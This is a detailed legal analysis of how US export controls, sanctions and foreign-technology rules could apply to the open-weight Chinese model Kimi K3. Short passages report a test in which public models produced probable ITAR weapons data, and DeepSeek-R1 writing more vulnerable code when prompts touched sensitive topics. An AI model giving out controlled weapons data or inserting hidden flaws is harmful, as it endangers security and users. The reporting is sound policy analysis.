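Existing controls might already cover a model trained for weapons work, without a new listing. If a defence contractor fine-tuned K3 on unpublished missile-guidance data to help engineers design a seeker, the new weights would probably be software directly related to a defense article, and therefore already technical data. The original K3 files would be unaffected. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats the status of weights and training data as a central question for start-ups that work with the Pentagon.

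To list a general-purpose model, the State Department would have to find that it provides a critical advantage and describe what the listing covers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that control lists depend on technical specifications. Officials would therefore need a measure such as training operations or test scores, and would face the same problem with derivatives that Commerce had with 4E091. To list K3, they would also have to explain what advantage the United States protects by refusing to export a file that every foreign government can already download. The department has not publicly listed any general-purpose model, and Commerce issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

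If the department did list K3, and took the strict view of publication, the consequences would differ among the four parties.

| Party | What it could still do | What would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Distribute the files from China | Exports from the United States |
| A US host that stores the files | Keep them, and offer them to verified US persons | Any download by a foreign person, even one in the United States |
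| A US business that builds on K3 | Run and modify it with US staff | Giving the weights to foreign employees or customers |
| A private person with a copy | Keep it and run it | Sending it abroad, or giving it to a foreign visitor |

So listing K3 would make existing copies risky to share, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, but it would not make the copies themselves illegal.

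Listing K3's weights under ITAR would restrict many derivative models too. A listed article stays under ITAR control when someone builds it into a larger product, however small its share. A compressed K3, a fine-tune or a merge would contain listed weights, and a company selling a coding tool that included any of them would need a licence for each foreign sale. A distilled model contains none of K3's weights and would probably not be controlled, unless the entry covered it explicitly.

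The Arms Export Control Act, unlike Commerce's rules, also covers imports. The Justice Department's firearms bureau controls permanent imports under a separate list, made up mostly of weapons, ammunition and military vehicles, and generally bars importing munitions from China. If weights were on that list, downloading K3 from a Chinese server might count as an illegal import. This would come closer than any export rule to what the officials worried about K3 wanted. But the theory is untested for downloads, and an import ban would not cover copies already in the country or copies Americans get from each other.

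### Encryption as a munition

The government has treated general-purpose software as a munition before. Until 1996 the Munitions List included cryptographic systems and software capable of keeping information secret. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* was outside the ITAR, but that a floppy disk holding source code printed in the book was a defense article, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

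President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum that day, he wrote that people outside the military increasingly used encryption to protect their data and communications, that the market mattered to the American economy, and that Commerce could control exports without compromising foreign policy (Clinton, 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Commerce took over the encryption items with an interim rule in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December.

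Clinton's order, archived as EPIC's *Executive Order* (1996), kept encryption software under export controls because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might convey to a reader, and barred officials from treating it as "technology". In the accompanying memorandum, Clinton provided that if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls, encryption would return to the Munitions List where the law permitted.

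Clinton's reasons apply more strongly to K3. It writes code and translates documents for ordinary businesses, and civilians far outnumber soldiers among the users of such models. If the State Department listed it, the industry would make the same arguments that got encryption off the list, probably sooner. A regulator who still wanted to control weights could use the order's idea of functional capacity, which fits a table of numbers at least as well as it fitted source code.

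### What a model writes

A model that is not on the Munitions List can still produce information that is. The Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction questions for DDTC. The testers asked publicly available models from four leading American developers direct questions about several Munitions List categories, without trying to get around safeguards. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the institute's own account in Just Security, reports that every model produced information that would probably qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

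This is decent evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of its size. The items were not designed to check whether the answers were correct, and a confident but wrong missile design would be much less dangerous than a correct one. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid publishing a guide.

The institute gives three reasons why a model's answers may not be in the public domain, even if the model learned from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some of its training data may have been on the open internet without passing through any of the ITAR's approved routes into the public domain. And an answer to one user is not a publication. The first reason seems the most important, because the value of a design often lies in putting known facts together correctly.

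Controlling a model's outputs differs from controlling its weights because the regulated event is one answer reaching one foreign person, which the company running the model can try to prevent with filters and identity checks. The institute considers that company the most defensible choice as the legal exporter, at least when it also developed the model. It adds that civil liability is strict, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the company. But the company cannot reliably determine users' locations or nationalities, and an expert may need hours to classify a single answer.

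The institute did not address open-weight models. Its reasoning would put an American company that runs K3 for foreign customers in roughly the same position as a closed developer. A person in Ohio who gets a weapon design from a private copy does not export it until a foreign person receives it. If someone in Tehran gets the design from a local copy, there may be no American exporter.

A model's ability to produce controlled information does not make its weights technical data. K3 is a general-purpose model, so it is not "directly related" to missiles. The government would have a better argument if a model had memorised a controlled document and could reproduce it, because the weights would then, in some sense, contain the document. But the government would have to show this for each model, and a derivative model might no longer be able to reproduce the document.

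### Restricted Data

The ITAR restrict who may receive technical data, but they do not make it secret among Americans. The Atomic Energy Act imposes secrecy even among Americans on a category it created, called Restricted Data. This category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category is exempt.

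Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that Restricted Data need not be government data or come from government research, and that the category applies even to academics. A physicist with no clearance who worked out a new nuclear weapon design at home could not lawfully publish it.

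The criminal provisions are narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. Communicating the data is a crime if done with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a lesser crime if done with reason to believe it will do either. Acquiring the data is a crime under the Act only if done with that intent. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation in advance.

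Prosecutors seldom use the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule. When they accused Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 of passing documents to Israel, including some with Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, they charged him with espionage instead. Trials are also awkward because prosecutors may have to reveal more of a secret to prove that it leaked. According to Mark and Scher, only one case has directly tested the rule.

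### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no security clearance and had worked out the bomb's basic design from unclassified reading, interviews and factory visits. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to stop publication.

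In March the court issued an order blocking the article's publication. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Warren decided that the risk of nuclear war was serious enough to justify an exception.

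Warren's order bound only the magazine and those acting with it, not others who could read the same sources. In September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published a letter by amateur researcher Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on the injunction or the born-secret rule, so the rule remains law and his decision does not bind other courts.

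The injunction held for about six months and failed once a single other publisher had the information. K3 had mirrors on its first day.

### A secrecy statute for weights

Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They argue that no agency has the power to do this now, so Congress would have to grant it clearly. They also want the statute to explain why publication would cause direct and immediate harm, since a court would require that before allowing a ban. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) proposes building speech protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

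A statute for weights would also have to define which weights are secret. This is harder than it was for atomic weapons, because their design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while "powerful AI" covers much of the software industry. Congress could define the secret by what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until the model has been trained and tested, which is too late if the weights are meant to be secret from the moment they are created. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training would work from the first day but, as with 4E091, might miss a model like K3.

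A secrecy law could work for future American models. Training one takes a large data centre, which few companies have, and the government could require those companies to keep the weights secret before anyone else had a copy. Chips would have a role similar to that of uranium and plutonium in nuclear control.

That comparison no longer holds after publication, because a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium, factories and years of engineering, while someone who downloads K3 has the finished product and can rent the machines to run it. Mark and Scher make the related point that the barriers to using a leaked discovery are much lower in AI research than in nuclear engineering.

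Publication does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, and a statute for weights could work the same way. Congress could declare K3 secret even though it is public, which would avoid the exclusion for published material that stops the Commerce Department from controlling it. The law could then require American hosts to delete their copies and forbid American businesses to pass on derivatives. If it followed the Atomic Energy Act, a person who merely kept the file would not commit an offence, because the Act requires intent to harm the country and possession alone does not show that. To cover such people, Congress would have to make keeping the weights an offence, as the Espionage Act does for national defence information.

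None of these measures would bind Moonshot or a user in Singapore who got a copy from a Chinese server. In practice, they would keep K3's weights from few people other than law-abiding Americans.

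## Blacklisting the developer: the Entity List and sanctions

The government can also act against Moonshot AI without deciding how the law should classify Kimi K3's weights. The Commerce Department can add a foreign company to its Entity List, which restricts what others may send to it. The Treasury can impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Officials threatened Moonshot with both in July 2026. The two measures have very different effects on someone who wants to download a model.

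### What an Entity List entry restricts

Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide together which companies to list. They need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe a company is acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy, but they do not have to prove that it has already done so. When Commerce added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce did not say any diversion had happened.

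The entries for those companies require a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", and Commerce will review applications under a "presumption of denial". Anyone who wants to send one of those companies an American chip, an unpublished American program or even an ordinary American office computer therefore needs a licence, which Commerce will probably refuse.

If Commerce listed Moonshot, an American could still download K3 from it, pay for its online service and accept its licence, because a listing restricts exports to the company, not purchases from it. Notebookcheck, a technology site, wrongly told readers in July that a listing would mean no access to Kimi without a licence. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that Treasury sanctions usually focus on the parties to a transaction, while Commerce controls limit the export of particular goods. The Entity List is easy to misread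 because it has features of both, naming a party but controlling only the items that go to it.

An American business that works closely with a listed developer would still need a licence for some exchanges. For example, if an engineer at a US host found a fault in K3's code, she would need a licence to email Moonshot a fix, because the fix would be unpublished American software. If she posted the same fix on a public website, it would be published and fall outside the rules, and Moonshot could download it like anyone else.

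If Moonshot were added to the Entity List, it would mainly lose supplies. Commerce's chip rules already apply to it, but a listing would extend the restrictions to everything else subject to the EAR, including engineering software and less advanced hardware. It would probably also deter some banks and investors that have no legal duty to avoid the company.

### Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Commerce put Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu has kept publishing weights, and its models have become more capable. An American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general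 release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. On 23 November, 22 months after the listing, Zhipu released another model, GLM-5.4.

Other measures seem to have slowed Zhipu more than the listing has. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a larger model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. An unnamed source blamed this partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation, and expected the new computing rule to push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The computing rule applies to both companies, although Commerce has listed only Zhipu. The listing may have slowed Zhipu too,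 though nobody can check this, but it has not kept the company's weights from Americans.

A company can meet the legal test for the Entity List and still be left off for diplomatic reasons. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, is not on the list, although a senior State Department official has said that it supported China's military and intelligence operations. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a Reuters report from June that in 2025 an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held back for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

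Moonshot had also not been listed by the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted on 15 October that Commerce had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and the seven companies Commerce added in November did not include Moonshot. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) identifies one of the seven as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Commerce listed the subsidiary over chips, not models, and did not list Alibaba itself.

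### How emergency sanctions work

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Before using it, the President must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat", largely from abroad, to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and declare a national emergency. Courts rarely second-guess the finding. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades.

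The Treasury might be able to sanction Moonshot without the new emergency declaration that officials suggested in July. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and his order, as later presidents have amended it, covers foreign companies that knowingly profit from trade secrets stolen by computer.

The second requirement is property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury defines an interest very broadly, including indirect ones. Money that Moonshot keeps in a New York bank clearly qualifies, and so does its contract with an American host. It is much less obvious that Moonshot still has an interest in a file on a stranger's disk.

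Third, the President forbids dealings in that property, usually by letting the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) name the targets. IEEPA lets him prohibit acquiring, holding, using, transferring and importing the property, among other things, but it does not let him take ownership of it. Stephan and Kent (2025), in *Does the President Have Power to Impose Tariffs*, explain that Congress wrote IEEPA to separate peacetime sanctions from the wartime powers of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and left out the wartime power to take title to foreign property. Congress later allowed limited confiscation during armed conflict. The Treasury could freeze any copyright Moonshot holds in K3, but outside that exception it could not take over the copyright and sue American hosts for infringement.

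A person who breaks the rules faces a civil fine of up to about $378,000 at the 2025 rate, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Even a free download could in theory draw a fine of up to the fixed amount. The Treasury can impose a civil fine without showing that the person knew about the sanctions. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

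Blocking is the strictest kind of sanction under the Act. Americans who hold a blocked company's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. They must also stop dealing with the company and with any business in which it owns a stake of half or more. OFAC can make exceptions through general licences, which allow everyone to carry out a particular type of transaction.

### The July threats and the October sanctions

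On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but would examine Chinese ones for stolen intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an American model.

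Three months later, the government sanctioned Chinese AI companies for theft, but not Moonshot. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which targets foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The main target, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, was the start-up of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The judge later threw out the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing. The other four targets were MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three entities linked to it.

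In its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), OFAC blocked the MiraclePlus funds' property, restricted loans to them, barred foreign-exchange and banking transactions, and stopped Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. It also issued a general licence for winding down existing business until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). MiraclePlus was an investor, so its case shows that such sanctions can reach beyond the alleged thief.

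The 2022 Act is harder to apply to Moonshot. Ding took confidential files from inside Google, whereas a company that distils a model trains on answers that the model's developer sells to its customers. Doing this through fake accounts may well break a contract and possibly other laws, but it is hard to call answers that anyone can buy secret. The government would also have to show that distillation happened on a significant scale, which Moonshot denies.

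To get around this problem, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly query and copy American models, and to consider them for both the Entity List and IEEPA sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). He later offered it to the House as the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (Huizenga, 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Because the bill concerns how a developer made its model, it would not cover an open-weight model made without distillation, however dangerous that model was.

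China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The next day it repeated the protest, objected to an American order about government use of Chinese AI, and asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). China had already retaliated in June, after Washington expanded a list of companies it associates with China's military, by putting ten American companies on its own export control list. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names the ten, which include defence suppliers and two producers of rare earths. China's order also forbids people in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them. The risk of further retaliation is presumably part of why DeepSeek's listing stalled.

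### The exemption for informational materials

The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. This exception could matter more for K3 than any of the Act's powers. Congress gave examples, including publications, films, photographs, compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds, and made clear that the list was not complete. Harvard Law Review compares the exemption with Commerce's exclusion for published software, since both protect access to information that already exists.

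Representative Howard Berman of California wrote the original exemption in 1988, after customs officers had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo. The Treasury later refused the broadcaster ABC a licence to pay Cuba for the right to televise the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana. It argued that the exemption covered physical objects and not a live broadcast, and a federal court agreed. Congress responded in 1994 by extending the exemption to information in any format and by any "medium of transmission", so a download is not excluded merely because it has no physical form.

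The Treasury kept another limit in its Iran and Cuba rules, which exempt only works that are "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. An American may import a finished Iranian film but may not help to alter it substantially or pay an Iranian studio in advance to make a new one. In 2003 the Treasury told an engineering society that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued the following year, and the Treasury responded with a general licence for ordinary editing and publishing.

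The Third Circuit Court of Appeals applied this reading to software in 2011, when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania who had marketed a chemical-industry database program and related services to Iran. He argued that the program was informational material, but the court deferred to the Treasury's view that the exemption did not cover unfinished works. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would have to interpret the exemption for itself. It might still reach the same result, because custom software bundled with advice looks more like a service than a publication.

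The exemption was most successful in 2020. That August, President Trump issued orders under IEEPA against the video app TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then planned to stop American app stores from offering the apps or their updates, and to cut off hosting and other technical services.

Two federal judges blocked the TikTok restrictions. Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin, and the remaining restrictions in December. Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia ruled for three people who made videos on TikTok. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between TikTok and its suppliers, not the videos. Both judges thought these restrictions were the indirect regulation that Congress had forbidden, because people could not exchange videos if the app stopped working. A third judge,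 Laurel Beeler in San Francisco, blocked the WeChat restrictions, relying on the First Amendment instead of the exemption.

President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, and no appeals court ruled on the exemption's scope. In 2024, Congress passed a separate statute to force a sale of TikTok instead of relying on IEEPA.

### Do model weights qualify?

The argument for including weights starts with the text. K3's weights are information in the ordinary sense, Congress covered every format, and the examples include CD-ROMs, which people used to distribute software as well as encyclopedias. K3 also meets the Treasury's test, because Moonshot finished the weights before anyone downloaded them. The exemption has exclusions for certain export-controlled material and for espionage, but they apply to exports from the United States, and an American who downloads K3 from a Chinese server is importing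 it.

But nearly everything on the list is something that people read, watch or listen to, whereas K3's weights make a machine do something. The government would argue that they are closer to an engine than to a book. It could add that if a useful table of numbers counts as informational material, so does every computer program, and a law meant to protect magazines would let sanctioned companies keep selling their software to Americans. The 2020 rulings are of limited help to the other side, because Nichols and Beetlestone protected the videos that users exchanged, and neither held that TikTok's own code was informational material.

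A court might well split the question, protecting the free download of a finished file while letting the Treasury ban the hosted service, where the answers do not exist until a customer asks for them. That seems the most natural result under the Treasury's reading, and it would fit the purpose of the exemption fairly well, since Congress wanted Americans to have access to foreign works and cared less about foreign companies' right to sell services. But no court has ruled on model weights, so a lawyer advising a large American host would be unwise to promise any particular outcome.

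### What a designation of Moonshot would forbid

The table compares an Entity List entry with blocking sanctions. The outcome under sanctions depends on whether the exemption covers weights.

| Act by an American | Entity List entry | Blocking sanctions, weights not exempt | Blocking sanctions, weights exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for Moonshot's online service | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
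| Signing a hosting agreement with Moonshot | Allowed | Forbidden | Disputed |
| Downloading K3 from Moonshot's page | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Downloading K3 from another user's mirror | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Receiving an update from Moonshot | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if Moonshot had already finished it |
| Running an old copy | Allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed |

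Moonshot itself would lose its American customers and most of its ability to use dollars, because banks around the world avoid companies that OFAC has blocked. It could still publish its next model from China.

A US host of model weights would have to close Moonshot's own account, because storing files for a blocked company is a service to it, but the mirrors on the same platform belong to other people. In August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program for concealing cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub, the code-sharing site, took down the program's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later, OFAC explained that Americans could lawfully copy the code and put it online for others to view, and GitHub restored it. Hugging Face might likewise take K3's mirrors down at first to be safe.

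Large hosts that run K3 for customers have a bigger problem because they need an agreement with Moonshot, and signing or renewing one would plainly be dealing with a blocked company. If weights are exempt, a host could argue that a fee for a finished model is like a royalty for a finished film. The argument is weaker for a modified model, because the Treasury's Iran rules do not exempt royalties on income that Americans earn from their own enhancements of an imported work. A host that fine-tuned K3 and shared the proceeds with Moonshot would be making a very similar payment.

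A small US business that builds on K3 has no separate agreement with Moonshot and pays it nothing, but relies on K3's public licence, which permits use of the model on certain conditions. The licence could be read broadly as a continuing contract with a blocked company, or more narrowly as permission that Moonshot gave once, in July, leaving the business with no ongoing dealings with it. The narrower reading is more sensible, though a cautious customer or insurer might turn the business away before the question is settled. Under either reading, the business could not ask Moonshot for technical help.

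Updates matter less for K3 than they did for TikTok. The first stage of the 2020 restrictions would have left TikTok on people's phones but blocked updates, so the app would have gradually worked less well. K3 runs without Moonshot's help, so an old copy would keep working just as well, though it would slowly fall behind newer models.

IEEPA mentions "holding" and "use", so it could reach a private person who has K3 on a disk. If Moonshot keeps a legal interest in every copy, that person is holding blocked property and must stop using the file and report it to OFAC within ten business days. That would be an odd duty to place on a hobbyist, and the Treasury would have little hope of enforcing it. Whether the law could support such a duty depends on what counts as property.

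### Tornado Cash and copies that nobody controls

The closest precedent is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about Tornado Cash that the Fifth Circuit decided in November 2024. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency deposits from many people and lets each of them withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders cannot tell whose money is whose. Its core is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a payment. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove many of these programs.

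The Treasury said criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. OFAC's designation covered the smart contracts as well as the people behind them. Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost before a trial judge in Texas but won on appeal.

IEEPA allows the President to block only property, so the appeals court asked whether an unchangeable smart contract is property. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from using it. Nobody could exclude anyone from using these programs, and North Korean hackers could continue to use them even under the sanctions. The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. The judges replied that a contract needs two parties,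 while a smart contract of this kind has nobody on the other side, and that the programs were tools, not services. They accepted that the Treasury had a real problem but thought Congress should update the law.

Much of this also applies to K3. Moonshot cannot alter, recall or switch off the copies in circulation, and it cannot stop a North Korean from running one. If this inability to exclude people is enough to show that Moonshot has no property in those copies, the Treasury cannot block a copy on a disk in Ohio.

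But K3 differs from Tornado Cash in two important ways. First, the person whose disk holds a copy of K3 owns that copy and can keep others away from it. A court would therefore be more likely to call the copy American property and then ask whether Moonshot keeps an interest in it. Second, the Tornado Cash developers had permanently given up control of their programs, while Moonshot still claims the right, under K3's licence, to decide which large companies may sell access to K3. The Treasury could argue that this right is the kind of foreign interest IEEPA covers. That argument would be weaker for a model released with no conditions, and weaker still for a distilled model that contains none of Moonshot's weights. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them.

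The ruling also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judges did not rule on smart contracts that somebody can still change, or on First Amendment questions. A federal judge in Florida had sided with the Treasury in a similar case in 2023, but that case ended before an appeals court could settle the disagreement.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the trial judge in Texas then barred the department from enforcing the old designation. But in August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although the jury could not agree on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. *Van Loon* may therefore protect a copy of K3 that nobody controls, but it would not help an American who kept doing business with Moonshot after a designation.

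### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used the Act to tax imports from dozens of countries, relying on its power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. "Those words cannot bear such weight," the Court wrote, as quoted in The New York Times' *What is IEEPA, the Law Trump Used to Levy Tariffs?*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court contrasted IEEPA with another trade law, Section 232, in which Congress explicitly mentioned duties.

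Ordinary sanctions remain available after the decision. IEEPA expressly grants the powers to block property and prohibit transactions, so the Treasury could still designate Moonshot and freeze its bank accounts. It could not charge American hosts a fee for each K3 customer, although that might have been an attractive compromise between a ban and doing nothing.

The ruling matters most for attempts to cover copies that are already in circulation. To forbid Americans to run a copy of K3 they already have, the government would have to persuade a court that a free file still belongs in some sense to Moonshot, and that running it alone at home counts as dealing in foreign property. The statute's wording, including "use" and "any interest", would support this argument better than it supported tariffs. But the government would be asking judges to read a law about foreign assets as giving it power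 over millions of private computers, soon after the Supreme Court refused to find a power to tax in the same law.

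## Rules on foreign technology and on companies that host weights

Besides controlling exports, the Commerce Department can restrict technology that comes into the United States. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. His Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Secretary ban Americans from acquiring or using such technology if it poses a serious enough risk. Harvard Law Review points out that the order targets imports, which would have made it a poor basis for the June action against Anthropic. That focus on imports makes the order better suited to restricting a Chinese model.

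The order relies on IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials limits it too.

### What counts as a transaction

Commerce carries out the order through regulations known as part 791, which let it review "transactions". Under eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions*, these include acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in and using a technology, as well as software updates and "the platforming or data hosting of applications for consumer download". A download counts as an import, and the parties to a transaction can include the developer, an intermediary and the end user.

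The regulations can apply even when no one pays for the technology. When Commerce finalised them in December 2024, some companies asked it to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions. It refused because some technology is provided as a free service, according to the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). Commerce also declined to remove "use" from the definition or to exclude information in the public domain. Publication therefore exempts K3 from the export rules but not from these regulations.

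CustomsMobile's *§ 791.1*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, sets out four conditions for a review. The transaction must involve a person or property under US jurisdiction, and property in which a foreign country or national has even an indirect interest. It must have taken place or been under way on or after 19 January 2021, and it must involve a listed technology, such as artificial intelligence. Downloading K3 in Ohio easily meets three of these conditions. The foreign-interest condition depends on whether Moonshot has an interest in a free copy on someone else's disk, which the Tornado Cash ruling makes harder for the government to show.

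Commerce must then find that a company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. A company headquartered in China qualifies, so Commerce would not need evidence that the Chinese government directs Moonshot. Finally, Commerce must find an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other "unacceptable risk" to national security or Americans' safety. The last criterion is so flexible that the outcome would depend mostly on what officials wanted and what evidence they could defend in court.

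### How a review runs

Commerce can start a review itself or at another agency's request. If it thinks a transaction meets the conditions, it gives other departments 21 days to comment and then issues an initial determination. The companies have 30 days to dispute it or propose remedies, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 791.107*. Commerce then bans the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions. The deadline for this final step is 180 days, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 791.109*, but the Secretary can extend it.

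A review can cover a whole class of transactions. By the end of 2024, every review had covered all the technology from a single supplier, because the supplier was the source of the risk. Commerce can also write a rule for a category of products, as it did for Chinese and Russian connected-vehicle technology in January 2025. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that Commerce use either approach for Chinese AI, by naming developers such as Moonshot or by using test results to define which models and uses to restrict.

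### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce has used the single-supplier approach against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce served its initial determination in October 2023, rejected Kaspersky's proposed remedies, and signed a ban on 14 June 2024, almost three years after the referral.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) relies mainly on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. Russian law requires the company to help the security services. Its antivirus software runs at the core of a computer's operating system, where it can inspect every file, and it sends information about suspicious files back to the company. Kaspersky could also deliver malicious code in an update, or leave chosen customers unprotected against a new virus.

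The ban took effect in two stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September, it could not send them updates or run its data-collecting network on their machines, and Americans could not legally resell the software, build it into other products, or license it for either purpose. The ban covered "white-labeled" products, which other companies sell under their own names, because their users were less likely to know whose code they were running. Commerce exempted training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational or educational.

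The Bureau of Industry and Security told people who already had Kaspersky's antivirus software that they could keep using it without legal penalties but would bear the security risks themselves. The regulations cover "use", so allowing it was a policy choice, and an easy one because antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates. In September, Kaspersky used its own update system to remove the program from many American computers and install another company's product, UltraAV.

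### The same ban applied to Kimi K3

The ban on updates would barely affect K3, because it runs without Moonshot's help and Moonshot has no update system through which it could remove the model. The ban on collecting data would affect only Moonshot's own online service, because a copy of the weights on an American server sends nothing to Moonshot.

The lack of a connection also weakens the case for a ban. Commerce considered Kaspersky dangerous largely because the company had continuing access to its customers' machines. For a locally run K3, Commerce would have to show that the file itself is dangerous. The 62 kilobytes of Python code that come with the weights could hide an ordinary attack. Engineers can read or replace that code, but they cannot read the 2.8 trillion weights in the same way.

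Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, provides some evidence of this kind of risk. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This does not show that anybody planted the flaw, and Commerce would need results for K3 itself.

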